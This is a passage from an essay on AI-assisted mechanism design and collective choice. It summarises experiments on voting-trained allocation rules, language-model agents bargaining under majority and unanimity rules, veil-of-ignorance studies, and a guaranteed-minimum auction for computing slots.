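The researchers controlled the agenda, because participants could choose only between the two rules they had played. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that reduces this control. Researchers start with a random rule, ask people to vote between two games played under it, train a better rule on the votes and repeat. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Researchers still choose the game,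 the voters and how to count the votes. Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that people who know their choices will train the rule may try to influence it.

A rich player was always outnumbered three to one, but had some leverage because they could stop contributing. In unequal groups, another AI rule, trained on purely self-interested simulated players, paid mostly the poor. The rich players quickly stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Overall, 57.2% of participants preferred the original AI rule. A religious minority that contributes little to a shared fund can't protect itself by withholding contributions. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and suggest building protection for minorities into the AI's training goal.

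A follow-up paper, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), describes an AI trained to maximise players' total earnings instead of votes. The AI distributed resources from a common pool that players could replenish. Under equal shares, the pool usually collapsed, and only 5% of games reached round 40 with all four players active. No game reached that point with all four active when shares depended on what players had given back, because players who received little could return little and fell further behind. The AI's rule kept at least one player active to the end in 65% of games, and all four in 55% of those. It often cut players off, but only briefly. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that they could explain, and it was more popular.

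If AI agents vote for their principals, control of the agenda may matter even more. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), agents represented three groups, and one agent chose the only plan that went to a vote. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if no plan passed. The second group's agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the agent in control offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second group's agent vetoed it, so the groups got 41, 42 and 42.

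In 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted, each played twice under each voting rule, majority voting passed 15 of 24 plans, all at one group's expense. Unanimity passed two, and both benefited everyone. Giving every group a veto therefore protects a permanent minority from new losses, but it also preserves any existing arrangement that treats the minority badly. In a separate experiment under unanimity, Ali showed the agent in control how many groups would gain from each plan, and agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. The experiments used one model at a time and a short list of plans, so real negotiations could go differently.

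### Choosing without knowing one's place

People might protect minorities better if they didn't know whether they would be in one. The philosopher John Rawls called this choosing behind a "veil of ignorance". Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for five studies of this idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. Each participant harvested trees in a group with three computer programs, and some members' fields had many more trees than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-placed members or maximize the total harvest by helping the best-placed. Some chose before they knew which field was theirs, and others chose afterwards.

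In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field chose to help the worst-placed more often. They were also more likely to stand by that choice. In the second study, some participants later had a selfish reason to switch from helping the worst-placed. Of those who had chosen without knowing their field, 66% kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known it.

The veil had no clear effect on the choice in the fifth study, which showed people charts labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B" without describing the principles in words. Whoever writes the descriptions may therefore influence the result. The researchers also offered only two principles, so participants could not choose to maximize the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found this compromise popular in an earlier experiment, where groups of five students had to agree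 unanimously on a rule for distributing income.

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated that experiment with AI agents.

| Groups | Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | Highest possible minimum | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 groups of people | 23 | 1 | 7 |
| 33 AI groups, main comparison | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| 33 AI groups, Chinese models | 15 | 14 | 4 |
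| 33 AI groups, US models | 21 | 4 | 6 |
| 34 AI groups, English | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| 34 AI groups, Spanish | 17 | 0 | 15 |

The remaining groups chose other principles. If agents selected a rule for their principals in this way, the choice of model or language could change the outcome. A government that required everyone to use a national model would therefore influence the result without interfering in the vote.

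The veil also offers limited protection to a permanent minority, because it hides only where people stand on a scale everyone accepts, such as trees or income. Someone who believes medical care should never be for sale still believes it after forgetting how rich they are. The evidence comes from few places. The first three studies by Weidinger and colleagues recruited only UK residents, and Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students were Polish, Canadian and American. Weidinger and colleagues call for cross-cultural tests, though they note that other uses of the veil have given fairly stable results across cultures.

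### Local rules with trade between them

Communities could also keep different mechanisms and agree only on how to trade. Suppose one country auctions its computing slots, while another allocates them by medical need and forbids their sale. A clinic in the first country has a spare morning slot and needs one at night, while a hospital in the second has a spare night slot and needs one in the morning. They can swap slots without either paying the other, much as patients swap kidney donors.

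If the hospital could sell its slot to the trading firm for 80 dollars, the second country's slots would gradually go to whoever paid most. The country could tie each slot to a named user, but it can't control everything that happens abroad. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls how easily an agent economy spills over into the ordinary economy. The same is true between countries. If foreign services accept a country's tokens as payment, a domestic ban on selling them becomes much less effective.

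The larger partner is likely to set the terms of trade, because a country with ten slots needs access to a neighbour's thousand more than the neighbour needs access to its ten. Local control can also leave minorities worse off, because a local majority may treat them more harshly than a wider electorate would. Being free to join another community's mechanism helps only if newcomers can register for it.

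A layer of shared rules above the local ones could limit such treatment. Ghoroghi proposes one for AI agents in buildings, with ordinary rules that the parties can change and entrenched rules that can be changed only through a harder procedure. For example, a tenant's agent might be allowed to relax the agreed temperature range by one degree, but the limit on that power would be entrenched.

To decide which rules to entrench, Ghoroghi adapts an idea from the economists Buchanan and Tullock. They compared the harm people suffer from decisions made without their consent with the time and effort needed to reach agreement. Ghoroghi would entrench a rule if the worst harm from leaving it easy to change exceeds the worst harm from making it rigid. The harm from leaving rules easy to change often falls on absent or future people, such as the next tenant. Someone still has to estimate both harms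 and draft the rules, and a privileged group could use entrenchment to protect its own advantages. The scheme is a research proposal, so there is no evidence yet of how it would work in practice.

### A guaranteed minimum with an auction above it

The compromise that most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose can be turned into an allocation rule. The operator guarantees everyone a minimum and auctions the rest.

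Suppose the cluster has 20 slots over ten nights and guarantees each principal two of them. The firm and the clinic would win more than that anyway, so the guarantee changes only two nights, when the student takes a slot that the clinic would have won. Total value falls from 1,500 dollars to 1,420, a loss of about 5%. The firm also pays more on those nights, because it competes with the clinic for the one remaining slot and the price rises from 20 dollars to 60.

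If the student may sell the guaranteed slots to the clinic for 40 dollars each, the total returns to 1,500 and the student earns 80 dollars. A government that sees computing time as part of education might forbid the sale, while one that trusts people to judge their own needs might allow it. Both could use the same mechanism and change only the setting that allows resale.

The size of the guarantee is another such setting. With ten principals and 20 slots, it can range from zero, which makes the rule a pure auction, to two slots each, which leaves nothing to auction. Countries could therefore share the software and still disagree about how it should allocate almost every slot.

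Whoever chooses these settings controls the agenda. A minority whose members need more than two slots, or something the guarantee doesn't cover, still has to win the extra slots or other resources at auction. A later majority could lower the guarantee to put more slots up for sale. Entrenching the guarantee would make that harder, but people missing from the register would still get nothing.
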